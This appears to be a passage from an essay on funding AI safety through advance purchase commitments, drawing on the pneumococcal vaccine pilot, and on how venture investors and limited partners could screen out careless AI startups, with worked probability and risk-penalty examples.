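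The program did much less for invention. Two suitable vaccines were already in late trials when the donors chose their target. *The Advance Market Commitment Pilot for Pneumococcal Vaccines* (2016), an evaluation published by Gavi, the vaccine alliance that ran the program, found very little effect on the speed of research. Gavi's final evaluation found no evidence that the program had sped up the development of new vaccines. Prices fell less than the program's designers had hoped because a third supplier arrived late. By 2020, 82% of the money had gone to Pfizer and GSK, which the MSF Access Campaign (2020) criticized.

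An advance commitment could still help fund a safety tool whose benefits mostly go to people who don't pay. In the earlier example, the tool cost 7 units to finish and created 10 units of value, but its maker could charge customers for only 3. If a government promised another 5 units for a tool that passed an agreed test, the maker would collect 8 and investors would earn 1. The public would pay 5 for benefits worth 7. Every investor could read the contract, so none would have to guess whether the others believed in the tool.

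The test would be hard to write because there is no agreed way to measure whether an advanced AI model is aligned, whereas doctors can measure whether a vaccine protects children. A badly chosen benchmark would reward safetywashing with public money. For distant technologies, Kremer and colleagues suggest making users pay part of the price, so that a product that passes the test but is useless earns nothing. AI developers could pay that share.

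A promise to buy might work better for a narrower product. TamperSec, a company in the Catalyze program, is developing a box for AI chips that detects physical tampering and deletes a secret key in response. Governments could use these boxes to check that a rival country was keeping to a treaty, but no such treaty exists, so there are few customers now. Engineers can test in a laboratory whether a box withstands attacks, so a government could write a fairly clear contract for one. The vaccine evidence suggests that the promise would work best once a prototype exists.

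#### A subsidized herd

Public money could also cause herding. Suppose a government offers one large prize, and four teams pursue it, each with a 50% chance of success. The chance that at least one succeeds is 94%. If the government instead offered two smaller prizes for equally useful tools, and two teams pursued each, it could expect to get 1.5 tools on average. Kremer and colleagues recommend offering several commitments at once, some for quick results and some for distant ones. They also warn that companies with nearly finished products will lobby hardest and that politicians prefer targets they can reach before leaving office.

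Safety founders may also copy whatever funders liked last year. Funders can discourage this by letting several people make grants independently, as Manifund does, and by publishing which projects failed. Some crowding would be acceptable in return for more funding, though. In clean energy, the larger problem came when investors left. A purchase commitment or a lasting legal duty would give AI safety companies income after investors lost interest.

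### Rules that investors set for themselves

Before investing, venture firms could examine the harm a startup might do and refuse to fund careless startups. Tomei and colleagues count this due diligence as one of four ways that markets can govern AI, along with insurance, audits and purchasing standards. They describe an investment's value as its average return minus a penalty for risk, which is the spread of possible returns multiplied by the investor's dislike of risk.

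Suppose an investor values an investment at its average gain minus its spread multiplied by her dislike of risk. If the average gain is $10 million, the spread is $40 million and her dislike of risk is 0.3, she subtracts $12 million and declines. During a craze for AI, her dislike of risk might fall to 0.1, and she would value the same investment at $6 million. Tomei and colleagues think this happens during AI booms, which means investors become least careful when they are investing most. A fund that relies on a few enormous successes may not mind the spread. The formula also leaves out harm to other people unless the company has to pay for it, so due diligence will probably achieve little without liability or regulation.

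Investors' behavior supports this doubt. In a survey of 885 venture capitalists by Paul Gompers, Will Gornall, Steven Kaplan and Ilya Strebulaev, 47% said the founding team was the most important factor in choosing investments. In 2021, Amnesty International reviewed 50 large venture firms and three startup accelerators and judged that only one firm had a process for checking human rights risks that might meet United Nations standards. Firms may have improved since then, but the review came just before the AI boom, so few of them had adequate checks when it began.

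Limited partners have more reason than venture managers to care about safety and reliability. Suppose a pension fund has $150 million in venture capital and $850 million in other assets. If a serious AI accident cut the value of the other assets by 2%, the fund would lose $17 million, more than the $15 million it would gain from a 10% rise in its venture holdings. The venture managers would keep a fifth of the venture profits and bear none of that loss. Limited partners can also change how managers behave, as Chinese insurers did after a reform let them invest in yuan venture funds.

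Limited partners could ask managers to write down why they liked a company before learning who else was investing, and judge them partly on those reasons. This should weaken reputational herding, because a manager who made a bad investment that others had avoided would also be judged on the reasoning behind it. But limited partners would have to want this, and Nisha Dua complained that they were chasing the popular areas themselves.

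Refusing to fund careless companies also works only if almost every firm does it. Suppose 20 firms consider a careless startup and each has an independent 20% chance of investing. The chance that at least one invests is 99%. If half the firms always refuse, it is still 89%, and if 18 refuse, it falls to 36%. The same arithmetic helps a promising safety startup, because one firm willing to lead a round can be enough.
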